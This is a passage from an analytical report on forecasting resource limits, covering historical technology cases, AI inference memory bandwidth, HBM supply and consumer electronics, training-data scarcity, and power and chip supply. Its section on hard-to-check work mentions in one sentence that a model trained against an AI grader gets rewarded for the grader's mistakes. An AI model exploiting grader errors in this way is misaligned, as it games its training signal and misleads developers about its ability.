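A forecaster can avoid the problem by estimating the ceiling from something other than the curve. The chip designers who foresaw the end of rising clock speeds worked from how much heat a chip could shed and how its power use was growing, rather than from an S-curve fitted to clock speeds. A known binding constraint gives the same kind of information, which is the best argument for studying the inputs, as supporters of the first view do. But knowing the constraint doesn't tell a forecaster whether users will find a way around it.

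### The seven cases side by side

The table below collects the cases from the three preceding sections. "Original measure" means what people were forecasting at the time, and "wider purpose" means what they wanted it for. Unless otherwise noted, the delay is how far, in time, the original measure fell behind its old trend.

| Case | Scarce resource | Forecast | Original measure | Wider purpose | Delay |
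|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor clock speed | Power per chip | Steady rise of 40% per generation | Stagnation near 3 GHz | Computing kept growing on many cores | About 15 years to reach 6.2 GHz |
| Aircraft speed | Fuel, and tolerance of heat and noise | Supersonic airliners take over | Stagnation since 1976 | Cheaper journeys, but no faster | 50 years so far |
| Memory wall | Memory access time | Memory alone limits programs from about 2003 | Compromise in program speed, later stagnation, mostly because of power | Programs that reuse data kept gaining for a time | Unclear, because power slowed the same programs |
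| Internet addresses | 32-bit addresses | Only a new address system can connect so many devices | Stagnation at 3.7 billion addresses | More than 30 billion devices online | None visible in the number of devices |
| Data centers | Electricity | Half of the American grid by about 2009 | No collision; use was flat worldwide from 2010 to 2018 | Computing grew 6.5-fold | None |
| Exaflop supercomputer | 20 megawatts of power | No practical machine in the foreseeable future | Compromise, at 0.79 of the old slope | Far slower on work that mostly moves data | 3 years |
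| Particle accelerators | Money | Tenfold gain every six years | Compromise, at 0.30 of the old slope | Physicists still found the Higgs boson, in 2012 | 18 years |

On the original measures, three cases ended in stagnation and three in compromise (judging the memory wall by its first years), and in the seventh the resource never ran short. None qualifies as a new architecture, though the exaflop machine came very close. The cases did better when judged by their wider purposes, which supporters of the third view would say are what matter. But it is easy to pick a purpose afterward that makes a forecast look good. Air travel, for example, flourished as a way to carry more people even though it stopped getting faster.

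This table can't be used to estimate frequencies reliably, because each case was included for illustrating a view well and because people cared enough to keep good records of it. Seven cases would be far too few even if they were a random sample. Three cases of stagnation out of seven would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from 10% to 82%.

To measure the frequency, someone would have to list predicted collisions before knowing how they ended, then follow all of them, including those people forgot because nothing happened. AI Impacts started from trends it expected to be dramatic, and Farmer and Lafond kept the technologies that went on improving, so neither provides such a list. Until one exists, a forecaster who puts a probability on stagnation is relying mostly on judgment about the particular case.

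## Can AI systems get by with less memory bandwidth?

An AI chip can only process data that has reached it from memory, so it sits idle whenever data takes longer to arrive than to process. A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are much too large to fit inside the processor, so they stay in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. The processor has to read them again at every step of writing an answer.

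In May 2026, Epoch AI worked through the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with 1 trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each second, the rack can do 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations and read 576 terabytes (TB) from memory. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses only 32 billion of its weights for any one token. Each weight takes up half a byte and needs two operations, a multiplication and an addition. To write one token for one user, the rack would therefore need about 28 microseconds to fetch 16 gigabytes (GB) of weights and 0.09 microseconds to do the arithmetic, so its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

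The time for a step is whichever of the two jobs takes longer:

t_step = max(t_compute, t_data)

The chip can load the weights for one layer of the model while it computes the previous layer, so the two jobs overlap. Engineers compare how long each job takes in a roofline analysis, which a lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast applies to the same kind of rack.

### Reading prompts and writing answers

To answer a request, the model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and caches intermediate results for each one. Then it generates the answer one token at a time, and for each new token the rack has to read the weights and the user's whole cache.

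Epoch AI's basic request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. If the rack serves B users together (the batch size), the times in milliseconds are:

| Stage | Computing | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Writing the answers | 0.3 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

The 868 is the time, in milliseconds, to read all 500 GB of weights 1,000 times. It doesn't depend on B because one reading serves every user. (With fewer than about a hundred users, the rack can skip the parts of the model that nobody needs at that moment.) Each user's cache is about 265 MB, and reading it 1,000 times adds roughly half a millisecond per user.

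So arithmetic limits the reading of prompts, and bandwidth limits the writing of answers. Operators take advantage of this with a technique called chunked prefill. While the rack waits for the data it needs to write one batch of answers, it does the arithmetic for the next batch of prompts. The time for a whole batch is then

t = max(1.3 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

and the limit switches from bandwidth to arithmetic at B = 869/0.8, or about 1,090 users.

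Epoch AI puts the switching point at about 870 users because its combined formula uses 0.5 × B for second-stage computing, although it had earlier calculated 0.3 × B. The smaller figure fits the hardware, since over 1,000 tokens each user needs 0.09 milliseconds of arithmetic for the weights and about 0.19 for attention, the step that relates each new token to the cached ones. The larger figure seems to have been copied by mistake from the data column. Correcting it raises the switching point by a quarter and the rack's maximum output by 15%.

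| Users | Moving data | Computing | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 0.13 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 500 | 1.12 s | 0.65 s | 447,000 | 890 |
| 1,090 | 1.41 s | 1.42 s | 769,000 | 710 |
| 2,000 | 1.87 s | 2.60 s | 769,000 | 380 |

Up to the switch, extra users cost little. After it, they slow everyone down and add nothing to the total.

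Real racks fall short of these figures, especially on bandwidth. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs of a nearly identical language model, it found that the chips reached about 65% of their stated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their stated bandwidth, and that each token took an extra 5 milliseconds. This lowered the estimate for the rack from a little over 600,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Using the two percentages in the formula above moves the switch from 1,090 users to several thousand, so bandwidth is the limit far more often than you would expect from the specifications. Faster memory would not fix all of the bandwidth shortfall, because the 30% also reflects time that chips spend passing data to each other.

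Epoch AI finds that with prompts of 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the main limit at only 130 users, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. Coding agents also use long prompts, but they send almost the same text at every step, with a little added at the end, so the rack can reuse the old cache instead of reading everything again. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, describes this reuse as extremely high. If the prompt is already in the cache, the comparison is between 0.3 × B for arithmetic and 868 + 0.5 × B for bandwidth, so bandwidth is the limit for any number of users.

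At the other extreme, a server with a single user can have bandwidth to spare. SemiAnalysis calculates that an eight-chip server has enough bandwidth to generate 3,047 tokens a second for one user of GLM-5, another open model, but reports that real servers fall far short of this. They lose time starting and coordinating many small programs on the chips. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) studies the same problem in robots and vehicles, where one machine waits for each token. As with the old memory wall, delay and bandwidth are separate limits, so adding bandwidth doesn't remove the delay.

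### One chip and the whole fleet

In Epoch AI's totals for the world's AI chips, memory bandwidth grows faster than arithmetic, by 4.1× a year against 3.4×. Comparing only Nvidia's GB200 rack with its successor, the GB300, would suggest that bandwidth is falling behind, because the GB300 does 1.5 times as much 4-bit arithmetic with the same bandwidth.

Both can be true because the totals depend on which chips people buy. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists a bandwidth of 3.35 TB a second for Nvidia's H100 and 4.8 for the H200. The two have the same processor, so the H200 offers 43% more bandwidth but no more arithmetic. In Epoch AI's model of sales, the H200's share of combined H100 and H200 sales rose from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 85% in early 2025, which raised total bandwidth relative to total arithmetic. The GB300 lowers that ratio, and the fleet figures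 run only to the end of 2025, so bandwidth may not keep growing faster than arithmetic.

The H200 was also a fair test of how much memory matters. According to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's analysis, it produced up to 1.9 times as many tokens as the H100 on one model. The H200's 43% extra bandwidth can't explain all of that gain. It also has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB, which probably let it serve more users at once.

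The gap between arithmetic and bandwidth growth per chip also depends on how a forecaster counts operations. The H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, while its successor, the B200, does 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations or 9,000 trillion 4-bit ones. If the forecaster compares each chip's highest figure, arithmetic grew 4.5-fold and bandwidth 2.4-fold. But that comparison mixes 8-bit and 4-bit operations, and a 4-bit weight takes half as long to fetch as an 8-bit one. At 8 bits on both chips, arithmetic grew 2.3-fold, about as much as bandwidth.

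None of the fleet's growth rates is likely to last. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total computing capacity has grown 3.3× a year since 2022. Sales of new capacity have grown only 2.5× a year since 2024, and total capacity can't grow faster than sales for long. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence that sales growth has slowed further, although the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

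Arithmetic has also become a poor guide to how much work the fleet can do, so Epoch AI built its Inference Performance Index, which rates chips on their memory and the links between them as well as on arithmetic (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). In November 2026, Li combined the index with sales data and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6× (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Each unit of arithmetic therefore supported 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. These figures cover only one year, and part of the gain may come from a one-time change, such as replacing small servers with 72-chip racks.

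### Ways to save bandwidth

Batching saves the most bandwidth, as the table of users shows. Going from 100 to 1,090 users multiplies the rack's output by seven with the same memory. But that memory must also hold every user's cache. The GB200 rack has 13.4 TB, and a cache for 128,000 tokens takes about 4 GB, so only about 3,200 users with caches that size would fit. The GB300's extra memory raises this to about 5,000.

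Kimi K2.6 also compresses its cache. For each token, each layer of the model would normally store 16,384 numbers, and the compressed version has 512. Without compression, the rack would spend about 15 milliseconds per user reading the cache instead of 0.5, and it could never write more than about 65,000 tokens a second. The cost is three or four times as much arithmetic in attention, which is cheap if the arithmetic units would otherwise be waiting. (Most other models shrink their caches in less drastic ways, so the gain over a typical competitor is smaller.)

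Speculative decoding, like this kind of compression, partly substitutes arithmetic for bandwidth. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a full read of the large model's weights, while each wrong one wastes some arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that this triples writing speed at a given batch size and raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times. It stops helping once arithmetic is the limit, and it lowers the number of users at which that happens. If the rack spends a third as long moving data, the point where arithmetic becomes the limit in the formula falls from 1,090 users to about 255.

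Lower precision more directly reduces the data that must be read. At 16 bits each, the weights of Kimi K2.6 would fill 2 TB and take four times as long to read as they do at 4 bits. But developers can't repeat this saving many times, because another fourfold cut would leave one bit per weight, and models usually become less accurate well before that.

Some operators read prompts on one set of chips and write answers on another, instead of balancing the two stages on one machine. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) counts this separation among the standard methods of the top labs. SemiAnalysis points out that expensive HBM is largely wasted on reading prompts. It believes Nvidia designed the Rubin CPX, a chip meant only for prompts, because of this waste and HBM's rising share of a chip's cost. Operators also move idle caches out of HBM and into ordinary memory or solid-state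 drives, which saves HBM but uses more of the memory that goes into phones and computers.

Most of these savings are what Wulf and McKee called one-time boosts. The number of tokens that AI companies process has recently grown by around 10× a year. If that continued while bandwidth grew 4.1× a year, doubling the tokens written per unit of bandwidth would delay a shortage by only nine months. Smaller models save bandwidth because they have fewer weights to read. This saving is the most likely to recur because, according to Epoch AI, smaller models soon catch up with the largest models of the day. They don't help anyone who needs the best available model, which is usually large.

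### The market for HBM

Advanced packaging was the first bottleneck in AI chip production, in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). In this step, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity during 2025, and the shortage moved to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

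Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor silicon. They can get more silicon by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. They already buy almost all the HBM, so any more has to come from new factories or from production lines that now make other kinds of memory. Chinese customers were major buyers until the end of 2024, when Samsung shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks in one month. American export controls, rather than higher bids, then made them the first buyers to drop out.

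The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of the total rose from 52% (48–56%) in early 2024 to 63% (60–67%) in late 2025, where the ranges reflect uncertainty in the cost of HBM. Processor silicon's share stayed at 13–14%.

HBM's share went up even though total bandwidth grew faster than total arithmetic. In Jones and Tonetti's data, by contrast, computers' share of income shrank as computing became plentiful. The most likely explanation for HBM's rise is that buyers came to want more memory per unit of arithmetic. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM, and a B300, the chip in the GB300 rack, has 288 GB.

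HBM prices jumped in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. All three suppliers were effectively sold out by May, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

### Phones and computers

HBM is made of DRAM, and the companies that produce it also make most of the DRAM in phones and computers. When they convert a production line to HBM, less DRAM is left for everyone else. AI servers also contain a lot of ordinary DRAM, so AI companies compete for both kinds.

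The effect on other buyers has been severe. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) gives the latest forecast from the market researcher IDC, which expects phone shipments to fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027. That would leave them at 953 million, a quarter below the 2025 level and the fewest since 2012. IDC expects the average price to rise 16.5% in 2027, to $682. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports a similar forecast for computers.

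A phone needs memory and a processor in nearly fixed proportion, so the DRAM shortage also hurts companies that make phone processors, even though they don't use DRAM themselves. *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) describes the drop in phone processor sales. AI companies may also gain from this drop, because making fewer phone processors leaves more advanced silicon for AI chips.

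The shortage hurts sales of cheap devices most, as the simple theory of rationing by price predicts. In *AI memory crunch hits smartphones and PCs, splitting winners from losers*, an article in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, Li (2026) finds mass-market sales weakening and premium brands pulling ahead. Even large buyers are looking for other suppliers. In *Memory shortages squeeze smartphone shipments*, Liang (2026) mentions reports that Apple and Samsung were considering Chinese memory for their phones, although Samsung is itself one of the three big memory producers.

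Most forecasters expect the shortage to end around 2028. Samsung warned in August that it could last until then (Amir, 2026, *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*). In early November, industry observers still expected memory prices to climb throughout 2027. By the end of the month, the research firm TrendForce had lowered its outlook for 2027 and predicted that contract prices for all kinds of DRAM would start to fall in the first quarter of 2028, a Japanese technology site reports (すまほん!!, 2026, *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？*). IDC expects phone and computer sales to recover slightly in 2028.

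TrendForce reasons that supply will keep growing and will relieve the shortage if server shipments grow more slowly. Lower prices in 2028 could therefore mean that factories had caught up with demand, that AI companies had cut their orders, or both. Only the first would support a forecast of fast growth in AI. The memory industry could also build too much capacity, a risk Howell (2026) raises in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS.

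### A compromise, for now

AI's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× during a year of shortage, so there is no slowdown to classify on that measure. But the outcome still counts as a compromise if growth kept its pace only because a competing use lost out, and buyers of phones and computers clearly have lost out. This verdict is provisional because HBM became the bottleneck in 2025, so the five-year test runs until 2030, and because Epoch AI's series for total bandwidth stops just before prices jumped.

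Almost all AI chips still depend on HBM. The techniques that save bandwidth run on the same hardware, so they are hard to call a new architecture. Two smaller companies, Cerebras and Groq, have built systems that keep a model's weights in memory on the processor itself, which is much faster than HBM. Working versions are already in use, which is a reason to take them seriously, judging by the supercomputer case. But memory on the processor holds far less than HBM, so a model with a trillion weights has to be spread over many chips.

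The compromise also can't last long in its present form, because phones and computers use a limited amount of memory. Suppose they used three times as much as AI does. If AI companies took all of that memory, it would be enough for one more year of fourfold growth.

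## Can computing power make up for scarce training data?

Running a model takes memory bandwidth, and training one also takes text. Until recently, nearly all of that text was written by people, and most of it came from the web. Buying more chips doesn't increase the amount people write.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight in the model and each token of text, so

C = 6 × N × D

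where C is training compute, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. With a fixed budget, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best balance was about 20 tokens per weight, now called the Chinchilla rule after one of DeepMind's models. Putting N = D/20 into the formula gives

D = √(20 × C / 6)

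The best amount of training text therefore grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows 4× a year, developers want 2× as much text each year. Compute for the largest language models has grown by an average of 5× a year since 2020, so their developers want 2.2× as much. The web's text grows only about 1.03× a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

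Developers can depart from the rule at a cost. Researchers judge a model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, and the Chinchilla experiments fit

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains because part of language is unpredictable to any model. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. A larger model shrinks the second term but doesn't change the third. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates that a developer with no more text could still gain as much by training larger models as it would from a hundredfold increase in compute with plenty of text. After that, the gains level off. At recent rates, compute grows a hundredfold in about three years, but getting the same gain without new text would take more compute and therefore longer.

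### Forecasts of when text would run out

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues counted text as high-quality if it had passed some kind of filter, as with books, news, scientific papers and web pages that readers had voted for. They estimated the stock at about 9 trillion words, with a range from 4.6 to 17 trillion. The largest training sets already held 2 trillion words and were growing more than 50% a year, so they expected developers to use up the high-quality stock before 2026. They expected lower-quality text to last until sometime between 2030 and 2050.

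In 2024 Epoch AI raised its estimate to 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It cites two findings by other researchers, which together account for most of the thirtyfold increase. Carefully filtered web pages could train better models than books and papers, which multiplied the usable stock by five. Models could also learn from the same text several times, which multiplied it by another two to five.

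The median date for using up the stock moved only from 2024 to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The crossing formula gives almost the same answer. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, or 5% of the stock. If demand doubles every year and supply grows 3%, the crossing comes after 4.5 years, in late 2028. The crossing would come sooner if developers made models cheaper to run by training smaller ones on more text than the rule recommends. With five times the recommended tokens per weight, the date was 2027.

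The first forecast has clearly failed as a warning of a slowdown. Its date has passed, AI test scores have been rising faster than before, and OpenAI's base models have improved faster since early 2026 at predicting unseen code. The second forecast is hard to score because its range of dates has only just begun. If the largest training set had doubled every year since Llama 3, it would now hold about 95 trillion tokens, which is a third of the central estimate but nearly all of the low one. Outsiders can't check this figure because OpenAI and Google did not publish how much data they used to train GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

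### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that training on the same text repeatedly does help, with diminishing returns. Up to about four passes were nearly as good as fresh text. In their formula, U tokens of text with R extra passes are worth

U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

fresh tokens, where R\* is a constant fitted to the experiments. When R is small, this is close to U × (1 + R), so a repeated token counts almost fully. However large R gets, the total never exceeds U × (1 + R\*).

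Extra passes can do harm, because the model starts to memorize its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else, but this formula assumes that at worst they add nothing. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models and found that each extra pass did more damage than the last, especially to larger models. They then tested three formulas by training a model with the size and number of passes that each gave for 500 million tokens of text and the same compute. The Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as fresh, gave 700 million weights and 10 passes, and the resulting model had a perplexity (an error measure based on loss) of 20.4. Muennighoff's formula gave 950 million weights and 7 passes, for a perplexity of 19.3, and the team's own formula gave 2.2 billion weights and 3 passes, for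 a perplexity of 17.7.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared training runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth between 87% and 102% of a fresh one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes at 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per weight. For 500 million tokens of text, their fitted curves put the best possible result at 164 million weights and 5.3 passes. Beyond that point, more compute made the model worse, however they divided it between model size and passes.

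When a model trains on the same human text for 5.3 passes, the 4.3 repeat passes are worth about half as much as the same amount of fresh text, so the whole run is worth about 3.15 times the original text. The 300 trillion tokens in the 2024 forecast already include a gain of this kind, so a forecaster who adds it again counts it twice.

### Spending more compute on each token

That ceiling depends on the training method. Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. Under the standard method, too many passes over the data or too many weights made the model worse. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero during training and so discourages memorizing. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, performance kept improving as models grew, toward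 a limit.

Ensembles improved the results further. An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same text, with different random starting points and orderings, whose predictions are averaged. Extrapolated to infinitely many infinitely large models, this method performed as well as the standard one would with 5.17 times as much text. A single small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

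*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reduced the compute needed for ensembles by saving copies of a model at many points in one training run and training each copy partly to imitate the one before. With 100 million tokens, it reached 12.9 times the data efficiency of a public baseline called nanochat, but returns were diminishing fast by then. Increasing the passes from 256 to 960 took 3.75 times the compute and raised the gain only from about 12 times to 12.9. That is equivalent to about 7% more text, whereas the Chinchilla rule would have called for 94% more for the same increase in compute.

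A simpler method is to hide random words in the training text so that the model can't rely on memorized passages. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that adding this to strong weight decay helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. They also found that having less text does more harm to larger models, which makes it harder to compensate for scarce text with model size. The Chinchilla formula rules out this effect because it has separate terms for model size and amount of text.

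All these experiments are tiny. The 2024 estimate of the stock is 1.5 million times the 200 million tokens that Kim's group used. The group projects that the gains will persist at larger scales, but a forecaster should be wary of extending that projection to the full stock. The more practical evidence comes from specialized text, where shortages are worse. When Kim's group continued training an existing model on mathematics, repetition and ensembling with 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on 73 billion.

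### Text written by models

Models can also write new training text, and they can produce enough of it. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. It is unclear how much another model can learn from this text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents as an encyclopedia article, up to 32 times. They trained a small model on the originals and the rewrites together, then tested it on ordinary web text. With 32 rewrites per document, the gain was equal to having 1.48 times as much real text, and it had nearly leveled off. Inserting written explanations between the parts of each document raised the gain to 1.80 times, with fewer signs of leveling off. Some of the gain may come from knowledge that the model that generated the text already had,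 because it was a version of Llama 3.1 trained on far more than the 200 million tokens in the original documents. The researchers argue that this doesn't explain the whole gain, but they didn't have the budget to train a capable text generator on the original documents alone.

Models that learn mainly from other models' writing can also get worse, a problem called model collapse. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in a million, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the successor can't learn it. Over several generations, the rare material disappears and the writing becomes more uniform. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened, and others in which mixing in human text reduced the damage. Rewriting human text can therefore add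 to the training data, but the original text still has to be included.

Compute is a smaller obstacle than it seems. In its 2024 study of scaling limits, Epoch AI considered using one model to write the training text for another with ten times its training compute. Writing out its reasoning step by step would cost the first model ten times as much per token, and would raise the quality of its output to roughly that of a model trained with ten times the compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, generating the text would then cost about as much as training on it. The total bill doubles, which is five months of growth at 5× a year. (The study called this speculative, and it also warned that quality could stop improving if nobody can reliably tell good output from bad.)

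### Images, code and private messages

The same study counted roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video on the internet. At 22 tokens for each image or second, that is more than 400 trillion tokens, which could plausibly triple the data available for training. It is much less certain that training on video improves a model's writing. Code seems to help more directly, and Muennighoff's group found that adding it could double the data for a language model.

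Private messages and social media posts would add perhaps 2 quadrillion tokens, enough for about another year and a half. Using them would violate their writers' privacy, and they are split among competing companies. Developers could also pay for new writing. According to Villalobos and colleagues, 10 million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

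The table uses the formula for one-time boosts to convert the measured or estimated gains into time. It assumes that demand for text doubles every year while supply grows 3%, and, generously, that each method works as well at full scale as in the experiments.

| Method | Worth, as a multiple of the original text | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding random words | 1.3 | 5 months |
| Rewriting each document 32 times | 1.48 | 7 months |
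| Inserting written explanations | 1.80 | 11 months |
| Adding images and video | 3 | 1.7 years |
| Repeating text about five times | 3.15 | 1.7 years |
| Strong weight decay and unlimited ensembles | 5.17 | 2.5 years |
| Ensembles of saved copies | 12.9 | 3.9 years |

A forecaster can't add up the delays, because the experiments used different baselines and several of the methods overlap. Even the largest delay would only move a 2028 crossing to about 2032.

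### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning, which takes a growing share of training compute, needs a different kind of data. The model attempts a task many times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. The checker can run tests on a computer program or verify every line of a formal proof. One problem can yield thousands of attempts, so compute does produce new training data here.

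Using computing power to generate training data worked first in games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself, and for the related AlphaGo Zero the company used about 100 times as much compute to play games as to train the network. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests that self-generated experience may overcome the shortage of text "relatively smoothly". It also lists recent AI achievements, including faster algorithms for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). No existing text contained those algorithms, so AI's abilities in mathematics are no longer limited to what people have written down.

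This method can replace human text for the skill it trains, although language models still learn from human text first. It also needs problems of suitable difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves. If the model succeeds with probability p, the variance between attempts is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half and only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. As models improve, old problems become too easy, and someone has to supply harder ones.

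The other new shortage is of accurate graders. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts at a hard problem are right, and that the grader accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 198 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the answers the model learns to imitate are wrong. More attempts don't change that proportion. If the grader accepted only one in 5,000 of the wrong answers, about 98% of the accepted answers would be right.

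Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that models can produce endless text, but independent confirmation that the text is true has always been scarce. They propose training agents in commercial markets, where a cleared payment or a delivered shipment provides that confirmation. An agent gets a clear lesson only if the market's own systems are reliable. If a website responds correctly 90% of the time at each of six steps in a purchase, the whole purchase succeeds 53% of the time, and many failures have nothing to do with the agent's choices. Ding and Wang both work at Alibaba, which runs marketplaces like the ones they recommend, but their argument about confirmation doesn't depend on their choice of remedy.

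### Where answers are hard to check

The case that data still limits progress is strongest for work whose quality takes years to become clear, or whose quality experts disagree about. A research director who picks ten projects may learn in five years which ones were worthwhile, and some of that will have been luck. A developer can't get those results sooner by running more attempts, because the projects themselves take years to play out. For this kind of judgment, what experts have written is still the main training data, and the methods in the table only get more use out of it.

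The usual reply is that judging work is easier than doing it. Epoch AI notes that reviewing a research paper is often easier than writing one, and suggests that AI models could do the grading. This probably works up to a point, but an AI grader also learned its standards from human text, and a model trained against it will be rewarded for any mistake the grader misses. Developers can instead hope that habits learned on checkable problems, such as looking for errors in one's own reasoning, carry over to other work. The disagreement is mainly about how far they do. Rising test scores can't settle it, because most test questions are ones that somebody knows how to mark.

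The classification therefore depends on the kind of work. The 2022 forecast doesn't fit any of the three outcomes, because much of its error came from underestimating the stock of training data. For work that can be checked, a new architecture is the best description so far. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen more than twice as fast since the appearance of reasoning models, which rely on reinforcement learning. That method was already in use before text ran out, which was a good sign in the supercomputer case. It is too early to classify work that is hard to check, but a compromise looks more likely there, with growth slowing toward the rate at which people can supply reliable judgments.

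## Can power, factories and finance expand in time?

Companies can order new power plants, chip factories and loans, though not more human writing. The new supply takes time to arrive, so a forecaster has to compare the time left until the crossing date with the lead time, which is the time between deciding to expand a supply and receiving it. There is no collision if the new supply arrives before the crossing date.

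### The 2024 study of scaling to 2030

The most detailed attempt at this comparison is the 2024 study in which Epoch AI expected power to bind first. Epoch AI first calculated that if training compute kept growing 4× a year, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. It then estimated how much of each input one developer could get by 2030, and how large a run that amount would support.

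| Input | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Time for sequential steps | 2–9 months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. According to the study, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, so the trend could continue through 2030.

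The margin for power was thin. Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 MW. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so a run 5,000 times as large would need about 6 GW. Epoch AI expected American AI data centers to have 30 GW, with a third of it going to the largest company, and assumed that 80% of that company's share could go to one run, which gives 8 GW. If the power needed for the largest run grows 2.2× a year and AI's supply grows 47%, the surplus lasts about nine months.

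Chip supply was less of a constraint. The training run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and the median estimate was that one developer could use 100 million.

### Checking the assumptions in late 2026

Chip supply has grown faster than the study's scenario required. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's chips, a training run on 20 million requires a world total of 100 million. Epoch AI now estimates that companies had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The total tripled that year, so about 13.5 million of those were sold in 2025. If annual sales grew only 1.5× a year from then on, the total would pass 100 million in 2028. At 2.5× a year, it would do so in 2027.

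Factories for the processors themselves could become a limit later. The four largest American designers of AI chips used about 12% of the most advanced silicon in 2025. If their use doubles every year while capacity grows 20%, the top of the study's range, they would need half of the world's supply in just under three years and all of it in a little over four. A new factory takes four or five years to build, so the decisions that matter for 2030 are being made about now. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and that its customers were still asking for more.

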